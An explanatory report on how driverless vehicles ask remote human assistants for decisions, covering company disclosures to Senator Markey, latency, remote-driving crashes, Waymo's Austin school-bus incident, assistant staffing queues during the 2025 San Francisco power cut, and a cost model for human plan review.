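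Regulators may not learn how often drivers override the system on real roads. Under the original UN Regulation 171, manufacturers must report each year how far their cars drove with the system active, how often it switched itself off and how often a driver became unresponsive. They do not have to report driver overrides, although an authority and a manufacturer can agree on additional reporting. Even a full count of overrides would not show how many corrected an error, how many reflected the driver's taste and how many interrupted a correct manoeuvre. To tell these apart, the manufacturer would have to record the plan that the driver overrode and simulate what would have happened if the car had carried it out.

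## How driverless vehicles ask remote assistants for a decision

A driverless vehicle has nobody on board to override a bad manoeuvre without being asked, and remote assistants usually aren't watching. The software therefore has to detect when it needs a decision, send a question to an assistant, and check that the answer still makes sense before acting on it.

Most public information about these requests comes from the companies themselves. In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey sent questions to seven of them: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Their replies describe what remote assistants may do and what the vehicles do without them. None of the companies would disclose how often its vehicles ask for help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his staff's report on the replies.

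### Following one request

A driverless car might contact a person when it reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and its software can't determine which lane they close. Waymo's *Fleet response*, a 2024 description of the company's remote assistance, gives this example.

Companies differ in what triggers a request. Waymo's software asks when a situation is ambiguous, even if it could confidently proceed. May Mobility's vehicles ask for approval when a choice they propose may take them outside the driving behaviour the company has approved in advance. In Tesla's robotaxis, passengers can also call for help. The trigger determines which mistakes a person has a chance to catch. If a vehicle asks only when it is unsure, it will not ask when it is confidently wrong. Requiring it to ask before every unusual action might expose some of those mistakes, as long as it recognises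 that the action is unusual.

Motional's vehicles are usually stationary or moving very slowly while a request is pending. Waymo's cars keep reassessing the scene, and according to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant has answered. If the car works out which lane is open, for example, it can drive on without anyone having approved the decision. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how many decisions people make.

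Waymo's system sends the question to an available assistant certified for that type of request. The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the feeds to see what happened before the request. If the car has missed a cone, the cone won't appear in the 3D picture, so the assistant has to find it on the video. Zoox's assistants can access what the vehicle's sensors detect, including sound, and the vehicle's planned next actions.

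In this example, the assistant marks the left lane as closed. The car then has to find a safe moment to move right, and it may wait or refuse. In a video published by Waymo, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. Once the road clears, the car reverses to make room, and the assistant proposes that it rejoin the road.

The session usually lasts only seconds, and then the assistant can take a request from another vehicle. If the answer doesn't solve the problem, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to collect it. The companies also keep records that can help them investigate a wrong answer. May Mobility, for example, records its assistants' screens, so an investigator could see what the assistant saw, although the company doesn't keep the raw data it streams to them.

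An assistant may also fail to answer. Aurora runs driverless lorries on motorways, where waiting in the lane would be dangerous. If nobody responds, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

### What the assistant may decide

The simplest request a vehicle can make is for a fact, such as which lane the cones close, while its software still chooses the action. This suits facts that people recognise easily and software does not, but the assistant may not see what the vehicle will do with the answer. For example, answering "No" to a question about a bus takes the same effort whether or not children are about to cross the road.

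The consequence of a decision is easier to see when the assistant is approving a plan. A Motional vehicle stops and sends the assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the assistant can approve or replace. May Mobility's assistants decide whether to allow the vehicle an exception to its usual behaviour. The company doesn't give an example, but a plausible one is crossing a solid line to pass a parked delivery van. The assistant would judge whether the exception is justified, while the vehicle would check for oncoming traffic.

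An approval can also affect more than the vehicle that requested it. Motional uses plans that its assistants have reviewed as training data, so that its software will need less help in future. If an assistant approves a bad plan and nobody removes it from the data, the software could learn to repeat the mistake.

An assistant has more influence when choosing a lane or drawing a path. At Waymo, the assistant can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. In one of the company's examples, a car meets a truck on a narrow, blocked street, and the assistant guides the car onto a private driveway, where Waymo's cars don't traditionally drive, to let the truck through. Here the person makes the plan and the software reviews it, the reverse of an approval.

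Remote driving gives the person the most control, and Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that allows it on public roads. Its assistants may take control only after trying everything else and when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. They can then drive it at up to 10 mph, for instance to move it out of a dangerous position without waiting for someone to reach it.

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained assistant can make it move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

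The table draws on the companies' letters and the further figures they gave Markey's office. Latency is one-way unless otherwise noted.

| Company | What the assistant can do | Remote driving | Stated latency | What the vehicle does without a connection or an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No | Not disclosed | Carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
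| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve those outside pre-approved behaviour | No | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Not stated |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest another path, or direct the vehicle to stop | No | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Moves to a safe position or stays in one |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No | 200 ms | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car forwards or backwards, restart systems | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed | Not stated |
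| Waymo | Answer questions, mark closed lanes, request a lane, propose a path | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Median of 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Looks for a safe place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No | 333 ms at worst | Can pull over by itself |

The last column is reassuring only if the vehicle can find somewhere safe to stop. Markey's office points out that the companies assume it can do so without human guidance. Waymo's 2 mph tool suggests this isn't always true, since the company built it for cars that have stopped still partly in a lane of fast traffic.

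The table also doesn't show how much the vehicles depend on people. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent, because its vehicles have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. But these are shares, so they don't show whether the total number fell.

### Which delay matters

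Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts when a vehicle suddenly needs guidance in a dangerous situation. The companies reply that their vehicles avoid collisions without the assistant. If that is true, the latency of the connection matters much less than Markey's office suggests, because the person is far slower than the network. According to Waymo, a response takes "a matter of seconds" on average. By the time the vehicle acts, the assistant's view of the scene is already out of date:

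age of the assistant's view = delay to the assistant + time to answer + delay back

If the assistant takes five seconds to answer, the total delay is about 5.4 seconds by Motional's figures (0.3 + 5 + 0.08). For Waymo, it is 5.3 seconds with an assistant in the United States and 5.5 seconds with one in the Philippines. A cyclist riding at 18 km/h covers more than 26 metres in that time, and the slower connection to the Philippines adds only one metre.

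A faster connection would therefore do little to keep the answer up to date. The vehicle has to check its surroundings again before it moves, and it should discard answers that are too old. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, but the company doesn't specify how soon a command expires. An answer about a road closure might still be fine after a minute, while one about a traffic light or a police officer's signal could be too old after five seconds.

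Latency matters much more in remote driving, because the person has to steer using a delayed picture. Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Neumeier and others as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car moves 27 centimetres at 2 mph and 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph, which is enough to mount a kerb. Tesla is the company for which latency matters most, but it didn't give Markey a figure. It said that its software checks the connection quality before accepting any commands.

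### Crashes under remote driving

Tesla's speed limit makes crashes less severe but has not prevented them. Electrek (2026) reports from Tesla's filings with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that in July 2025, one of its robotaxis failed to move forward and the safety monitor in the car asked for support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

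A third crash happened in Houston after the car stopped on a dead-end residential road. The operator drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blogger's analysis of the NHTSA reports, counts five Tesla crashes by November 2026 in which a remote operator was driving. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. Remote operators therefore mostly take over in situations that the software has already failed to handle, and they have to drive using a video link. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators drive, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rate.

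These crashes are also easy to miss in the data. A count based on the field for who was driving would find only three of the five, because in the other two reports Tesla mentioned the remote operator only in the written description.

Motorhead found no remote drivers in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. This is expected because neither company uses remote driving. It doesn't show that their assistants make fewer mistakes, since an assistant's wrong answer doesn't lead to a crash report if the vehicle doesn't hit anything.

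### The wrong answer in Austin

The school bus that the Waymo car passed in Austin on 12 January 2026 had stopped at about 7:55 a.m. in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

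The empty Waymo car approached from the other direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the answer came, another car passed in the lane to the right of the Waymo. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, bringing the number of vehicles that passed the bus to six.

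The NTSB doesn't explain in its preliminary account why the assistant answered "No". The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because the assistant had to give one answer about both the bus and its signals, and doubt about either could lead to a "No" that sent the car on its way. Flashing lights can also look dark if someone glances at the video between flashes, and the other cars driving past may have made the bus look inactive. These are guesses, but a designer could address all three by asking about the bus and the signals separately and replaying the last few seconds of video with the question.

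Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, while the unlicensed assistants Markey's office is concerned about are in the Philippines. The bus had already stopped when the car sent its question, and another car had time to pass before the assistant replied, so only an unusually slow connection would have mattered. A delay of 150 milliseconds would not have hidden signals that had been on for several seconds.

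Time pressure is another possibility. Waymo measures its assistants' performance on speed as well as accuracy. An assistant who knows this may answer a seemingly simple question without rewinding the video. The NTSB has not reported how long this assistant took.

### Why the car didn't reject the answer

All seven companies told Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice, and his office considers the Austin case a reason to doubt this. The objection is fair, but it applies more to some kinds of advice than others.

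Waymo designed its software to refuse unsafe paths and tests this for every release. If an assistant draws a path through a parked car, the software can reject the path because the vehicle's own sensors can detect the car.

In Austin, the lane in front of the Waymo car was probably clear, since the bus was on the other side of the road. Driving on was wrong because the bus's signals were active, which meant that children might be about to cross. A check for obstacles would not show whether the signals were active, which is what the car had asked. If the software could have determined this reliably enough to reject a wrong answer, it would have had little reason to ask.

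Zoox told Markey that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". A vehicle can detect such a conflict only when it perceives the relevant facts correctly. The assistant's "No" in Austin was wrong, but the car had no certain information of its own to check it against.

The software can still compare the answer with whatever evidence it does have. Suppose the car estimates that the signals are on with probability *p*, and assistants answer this kind of question wrongly with probability *e*. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is:

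p × e ÷ (p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e))

If assistants are wrong 2 per cent of the time and the car initially puts the probability that the correct answer is "Yes" at 50 per cent, a "No" from the assistant reduces it to 2 per cent. If the car starts at 90 per cent, a "No" reduces the probability to about 16 per cent. If it starts at 99 per cent, the probability is still about 67 per cent, so the assistant is more likely than the car to be wrong.

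A car that simply accepts the answer will drive on in all three cases, but one that combines it with its own estimate should stay stopped in the last two, since even a 16 per cent chance of passing a bus that is loading children is far too high. Waymo states in *Fleet response* that its software doesn't rely solely on the assistant's input. But the car in Austin had stopped for the bus, which suggests it had some evidence that the signals were on, and it still drove off after the "No".

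The calculation also needs an error rate, which Waymo doesn't give. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and confirmed that it followed an industry best practice. The audit covered training, daily operations and whether the work counted as remote assistance. A company can follow good procedures even if its assistants answer a particular question wrong too often.

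A wrong "No" can make the car drive past children, while a wrong "Yes" makes it wait behind a bus that has turned off its signals. It would therefore make sense to ask a second assistant only after a "No". If each assistant were wrong 2 per cent of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.04 per cent of cases. The real figure would be higher because both would be looking at the same video, and a lamp that is hard for one to see will be hard for the other.

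Waymo already uses a safer arrangement after a suspected collision. The car asks an assistant to confirm that a collision has happened, but it is designed to pull over whether or not the assistant confirms it, so a wrong answer can't keep it driving. Similarly, a car could stay stopped for a school bus until its own sensors show that the stop arms have folded in or the bus has left. This would sometimes hold up traffic needlessly, and a car that mistook a parked bus for an active one could be stuck for a long time.

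### The school bus problem after Austin

The assistant's answer was part of a larger problem with school buses. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update that it said all of them had already received by mid-November. The car in Austin used the same generation of the driving system, so it probably had the update when it passed the bus in January.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one earlier case in Austin, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street.

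NHTSA describes the original defect as one that could make vehicles pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. The January case fits this description, but so would a case in which the software drove on without asking an assistant. Better recognition of bus signals would help in both cases, since a car that reliably detects that the signals are on doesn't need to ask. But if the car still asks and accepts a wrong answer, Waymo also has to change the question or how the software uses the reply. Claims Journal doesn't report how many of the violations followed an assistant's answer.

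### When the vehicle doesn't ask

Remote assistance can't help if the vehicle doesn't recognise that it has a problem. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand.

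Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then updated its software to reduce the risk, but on 9 November three more cars entered coned-off freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

Neither Wilkins nor Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, mentions any involvement of remote assistants. If the cars didn't recognise the closures, they would have had no reason to ask about them. In 2024, Waymo used cones closing a lane to illustrate how its cars ask for help, but a car can ask only if it has noticed that the cones might mean something.

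Speed also makes it harder for a car to ask a remote assistant for a decision on a freeway. At 65 mph, a car travels about 145 metres in the five seconds that an assistant might need to answer. If it notices the cones from less than that distance, it has to slow down or change lanes before the answer arrives. For now, Waymo avoids the problem by keeping its cars off freeways rather than by adding more human review.

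When a police officer is directing traffic, the car may recognise the officer but not know how long to stay stopped. Hogan asks what happens if the car loses sight of the officer, or if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. An assistant watching the video could probably tell from the person's uniform whether they are an officer. But if a lorry blocks the cameras' view of the officer, the assistant can't see the officer either. Even if the assistant has a clear view, the officer may have raised a hand to stop traffic by the time the assistant's answer reaches the car.

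## How many vehicles can wait for one person's answer

Even if an assistant can answer in five seconds, a vehicle has to wait when every assistant is busy. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, according to its letter to Markey. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, which is enough as long as the vehicles need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused many Waymo vehicles to need help with the same question at about the same time, and some waited at dark traffic lights for an answer.

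### An ordinary day

How long a vehicle waits depends on how often requests arrive, how long each one takes and how many assistants are on duty. Multiplying the first two gives the offered load, which is the average number of assistants who would be busy if no request ever had to wait:

offered load = requests per minute × minutes per answer

Suppose 3,000 vehicles each send one request every 30 minutes, and 70 assistants are on duty, each taking 30 seconds to answer a request. The fleet size and number of assistants are close to Waymo's. Waymo doesn't publish its request rate or exact handling time, so those two figures are assumptions. The assistants receive 100 requests a minute, which keeps 50 of them busy on average (the offered load) and leaves 20 free.

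Requests don't arrive evenly, so now and then all 70 will be busy. Call centres use the Erlang C formula to work out how often this happens, and Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to remote operators. If A is the offered load and N the number of assistants, then:

T = (A^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

S = 1 + A + A² ÷ 2! + … + A^(N−1) ÷ (N−1)!

chance of waiting = T ÷ (S + T)

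With a load of 50 and 70 assistants, the chance that a request has to wait is 0.48 per cent, or about one in 210. *Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) gives the average wait for those requests as one divided by the spare capacity. The 70 assistants can answer 140 requests a minute and receive 100, so the spare capacity is 40 requests a minute and the average wait is a fortieth of a minute, or 1.5 seconds.

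The same 70 assistants can cope with a good deal more, but not without limit:

| Requests per minute | Offered load | Share of requests that wait | Average wait for those that do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.5% | 1.5 s |
| 120 | 60 | 15% | 3 s |
| 130 | 65 | 44% | 6 s |
| 138 | 69 | 86% | 30 s |
| More than 140 | More than 70 | Nearly all | Grows for as long as the surge lasts |

A manager watching only the waiting times would see little wrong at 130 requests a minute, but 8 per cent more requests would use up the remaining capacity.

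The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that every vehicle waits for an answer. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before an assistant replies, so the queue is shorter than the formula predicts as long as the cars can resolve requests themselves.

### When every car has the same question

Now suppose that a power cut affects 800 of the vehicles, and that each needs an answer after every two minutes of driving. If they kept sending requests at that rate, the assistants would receive 400 a minute and the queue would grow for ever. But a vehicle that is waiting at a junction doesn't reach the next one, so it asks nothing new. Each vehicle drives for two minutes, waits for its answer and drives on. Together the 800 vehicles send this many requests:

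requests per minute = 800 ÷ (2 + response time)

The queue settles when this equals the 140 requests a minute that the assistants can answer:

response time = 800 ÷ 140 − 2 ≈ 3.7 minutes

The response time includes the 30 seconds it takes to answer. At any moment, about 520 of the 800 vehicles are standing still, even though no assistant has become slower and no vehicle has broken down.

The calculation assigns all 70 assistants to vehicles in the power cut, although the other 2,200 vehicles still need help. If all the vehicles join one queue and the assistants answer in order of arrival, the response time rises to nearly eight minutes, even for vehicles in cities that still have power. If the other vehicles go first, they get their usual quick answers and those in the power cut wait ten minutes. The calculation also assumes that every answer takes 30 seconds, that every assistant can handle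 every request, and that a vehicle can drive on once it has its answer, which it often can't do in a traffic jam.

The number of vehicles that one assistant can serve before a lasting queue forms is:

vehicles per assistant = (driving time between requests + handling time) ÷ handling time

One assistant can handle about 60 vehicles on the ordinary day but only 5 during the power cut. A company that staffs one assistant for every 43 vehicles therefore has ample spare capacity on the ordinary day, but during the power cut it has almost nine times as many vehicles as its assistants can handle.

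### San Francisco on 20 December 2025

The real power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they may cross. Some lights were out from noon, but the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above its usual level, and answers slowed down. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

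The five quiet hours fit the table for the ordinary day, which shows that waits stay short until almost all the spare capacity is used. The cars' usual way of shortening the queue also failed because, according to the filing, cars that asked about a dark traffic light waited until an assistant had handled the request.

During the power cut, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Only 829 vehicles were there, an average of about two stops each, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both describe the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams or erratic drivers, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed outside help. More than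 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark lights, that would be fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

The assumed surge is therefore much harsher than the real one. In the 55 minutes between 5 p.m. and the suspension, 70 assistants answering a total of 140 requests a minute would have handled 7,700, nearly all after a wait of more than two minutes. The real cars were not all in the area at once, and they asked for confirmation at only some of the lights. The calculation shows how such a queue forms, but reproducing that evening's queue would require the request rate and waiting times, which Waymo has not published.

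Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is fair in that each car did what Waymo had designed it to do, but asking for confirmation at dark traffic lights was also a design decision. Waymo introduced the practice early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and admits that it had not yet adapted it to the size of its fleet.

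### What the waiting cars cost the city

Most of the stops only delayed passengers and the traffic behind. But SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

Firefighters can phone Waymo to ask for a car to be moved, but the phone line was overloaded too. The city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The cars waiting for an answer gave the city more reasons to call, so both queues grew together. From 1 July 2026, a California law requires such hotlines to connect callers to a person within 30 seconds.

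Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately. The company complied, and its staff and tow trucks had to retrieve about 60 cars manually. First responders moved two. These numbers are small compared with 1,593 stops, but an average doesn't show the harm one car can do by blocking an ambulance.

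### What staffing research assumes

Research on staffing has mostly been optimistic. Hampshire and colleagues estimate that one remote driver could replace 14,840 human drivers. They assume that a tenth of vehicles are driverless, each needs help once every 11,000 miles, and helping takes ten minutes. The 11,000-mile figure comes from the best record among companies testing in California in 2018, and measures how far cars drove between times when the automation disengaged or a person took over.

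Requests for advice are far more frequent than one per 11,000 miles. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so at that rate they would send about 360 requests a week. Answering them would take about 60 hours, which is work for two people. Waymo would be unlikely to keep 70 assistants on duty day and night for this. A ratio based on takeovers is therefore a poor guide to a system in which cars also request advice when they could probably have managed alone.

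Hampshire and colleagues recognise that requests can come in clusters. If a fallen tree blocks a road, the first driverless vehicle to reach it may need help, and so may the ones behind it. They estimate that the New York area would need 103 remote drivers at the busiest time of day if requests arrived independently, and 122 if requests were highly bursty. That 18 per cent increase, which seems manageable, covers only bursts around an unchanged average, whereas a power cut raises the average itself for as long as it lasts.

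The same estimates show why companies want to pool their assistants. Rochester, with 15 remote drivers, would need twice as many per mile driven as New York, because a small team must keep proportionally more people in reserve. Pooling works because a quiet hour in one place makes up for a busy one in another. This balancing fails when most requests come from one large event, and the delay then spreads to places the event didn't affect.

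*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models requests that arrive in large batches. The batches arise when a car predicts trouble and sends simulated versions of the next few seconds to many people at once, so that it already has a human answer for whichever one happens. The mathematics also suits a group of cars that all stop for the same reason. With batches of around 500 tasks, a fleet needed about 1,000 taxis before remote staff were clearly no less efficient than a safety driver in every car. Large batches remove much of the saving from remote assistance for small fleets, because that saving depends on requests being spread out.

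Goodall calculates that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every car were automated and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. If the government then ordered a lockdown that stopped the cars in Boston from driving themselves, about 147,000 vehicles there could need a remote driver at once. All 19,072 operators together could help 13 per cent of them, and fewer in practice because not all would be on shift.

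Other models set staffing levels in a similar way. In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021), the right number of supervisors is the smallest that keeps the risk of overload below a chosen limit. The risk stays below that limit only if requests arrive as the model assumes. University of Minnesota's *Could Remote Drivers Be the Future of Ride Hailing?* describes a model of remotely driven taxis in which a company with fewer drivers than vehicles can serve customers as well as before or better. When a trip ends, the driver can immediately switch to another taxi that is closer to the next customer. This use of fewer drivers also depends on some vehicles standing idle while others drive.

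In these models, assistants also work at a steady speed. But a person who switches between vehicles has to understand a new scene each time, and may slow down or get careless after an hour of answering without a break. Hampshire and colleagues point out that people under stress tend to consider fewer alternatives. During a surge, assistants could therefore keep the queue moving by checking each junction less carefully, and no one could tell from the waiting times alone.

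### Shortening the queue

The relation for the assumed surge makes it possible to compare remedies. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest as before:

| Change | Average response time |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 minutes |
| Twice as many assistants | 0.9 minutes |
| Half as many vehicles in the area | 0.9 minutes |
| 15 seconds per answer instead of 30 | 0.9 minutes |
| A request every 4 minutes of driving instead of every 2 | 1.7 minutes |
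| A request every 20 minutes of driving | 0.5 minutes, with no queue |

Hiring more assistants is the obvious remedy and probably the most expensive. To answer the 800 vehicles without a lasting queue, a company would need about 160 assistants for them alone, and most would have nothing to do on other days. They would also have to be trained in advance. Motional's training takes about 60 days, and Waymo certifies its assistants separately for each type of request. According to KQED, Waymo told the city's supervisors that it can bring in more assistants when demand rises, but it gave no numbers.

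Fewer requests per mile would also help, but only if the company doesn't cut staff in response. Waymo told Markey that its cars request help less and less often per mile, and that staffing will change accordingly. Suppose that ordinary requests fall by half and the company, staffing for the average day, cuts its assistants from 70 to 35. An ordinary day would run almost as smoothly as before. But if a power cut still caused as many requests as before, the response time during the surge would rise from 3.7 minutes to 9.4.

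The most effective way to handle cars' requests during a power cut is to answer the question once for all of them. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there treat dark traffic lights as expected. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the supervisors that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Staff also receive an alert when requests about dark lights suddenly increase, so they can mark the region before a queue builds up.

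When one answer applies to many cars, a mistake in it can also affect many of them. Some lights in a marked region may still be working. At others, a police officer may be directing traffic, as happened in San Francisco that evening, and a car would be wrong to treat that junction as a four-way stop. The car has to recognise the officer by itself, and the recall of November 2026 showed that Waymo's cars did not always do this properly. The car should therefore use the mark only to decide whether a dark light is plausible, and should still be able to ask about anything else that looks unusual.

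It also helps only with causes that someone has prepared for. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams in November because they couldn't get through flooded streets. There is no evidence that a shortage of assistants caused either problem. But both show how easily one event can stop many cars at once, and a message about dark traffic lights would not have helped in either case.

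Taking cars off the road works whatever the cause of a surge in requests, if the company does it early. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary, according to its letter to Markey. In December 2025, Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged, when many cars were already stuck. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped all service in San Francisco on 23 November 2026, before the next storms arrived. The city then had no stranded Waymo cars, but people who relied on the service had to find another way to travel in bad weather.

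If a queue forms anyway, the order of the answers matters. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Suppose four are lined up at a junction and all have requested help. If an assistant spends 30 seconds answering the last one first, that car still can't move. By the time it reaches the junction, the answer may be out of date and the car may have to request help again. Smith suggests that handling requests poorly in this way can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. A better system would first answer the car whose departure frees the most others, or the one that is blocking an ambulance. Waymo has since introduced a form of triage, according to SFCTA, but hasn't explained how it ranks the cars.

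Where the cars wait matters as much as how long. A car at the kerb can wait ten minutes without holding anyone up, while one in the middle of a junction causes problems within seconds. Smith argues that a vehicle that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached a proper safe stop, and that its system arguably belongs at SAE Level 3, not Level 4. He wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. At six metres each, the 520 waiting vehicles in the assumed surge would fill about three kilometres of kerb, and a car that has already reached a crowded junction may be unable to get to the kerb. Its system would have to choose whether to pull over one street earlier, before the length of the wait is known.

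## How often reviewers catch bad plans, and when review improves safety

Human review has drawbacks, including the time vehicles spend waiting for an answer. Whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks depends on how many bad plans reviewers stop and what the vehicles would have done without review.

### Bad plans stopped, good plans delayed

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a test for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. It compares the expected costs of misses and false alarms for each, taking into account how common failures are. The same reasoning can show whether a vehicle should ask a person to review its plans at all. It takes six quantities:

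- p is the share of plans that are bad.
- h is the hit rate, the share of bad plans that the reviewer rejects.
- f is the false rejection rate, the share of good plans that the reviewer rejects.
- L is the harm that a bad plan does on average if it goes ahead.
- C is the cost of rejecting a good plan, such as a delay.
- D is the cost of asking, such as the reviewer's time or the attention that a question takes from the road.

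If the vehicle would otherwise carry out every plan, review helps when:

p × h × L > (1 − p) × f × C + D

Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 plans are bad, and that reviewers reject 90 per cent of the bad plans and 1 per cent of the good ones. They stop 90 bad plans and 999 good ones, so only about 8 per cent of their rejections are right. An engineer who checked a sample of the rejections might conclude that the reviewers were useless, even though they had stopped 90 per cent of the bad plans.

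If questions took none of the driver's attention, these reviewers would be worth having as long as a bad plan did more than 11 times as much harm as a needless rejection. But the vehicle has to ask about all 100,000 plans. Suppose a needless rejection leaves the driver behind a lorry for 30 seconds, each question takes three seconds of the driver's attention, and a second of attention counts a tenth as much as a second of delay. The questions then do ten times as much harm as all the needless rejections together, and the reviewers are worth having only if a bad plan is at least 122 times as harmful as a needless rejection.

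L is an average over all bad plans, most of which don't end in a crash. If one bad lane change in 1,000 causes a crash, and a crash is as bad as a million half-minute delays, then L is 1,000 times C. Review is clearly worthwhile in that case, but it may not be as the software improves. The table shows what happens if the hit rate falls as bad plans become rarer and the other assumptions stay the same. The hit rates are illustrative.

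| Bad plans per 100,000 | Hit rate | Bad plans stopped | Bad plans let through | Share of rejections that are right | Review pays if L is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 950 | 50 | 49% | 12 × C |
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 | 8% | 122 × C |
| 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 | 0.6% | 1,800 × C |
| 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.03% | 37,000 × C |

When L is 1,000 times C, review is worthwhile only in the top two rows, mostly because the other rows have so few bad plans left to stop. In the last row, L would have to exceed 12,000 times C for review to be worthwhile, even if the hit rate stayed at 90 per cent.

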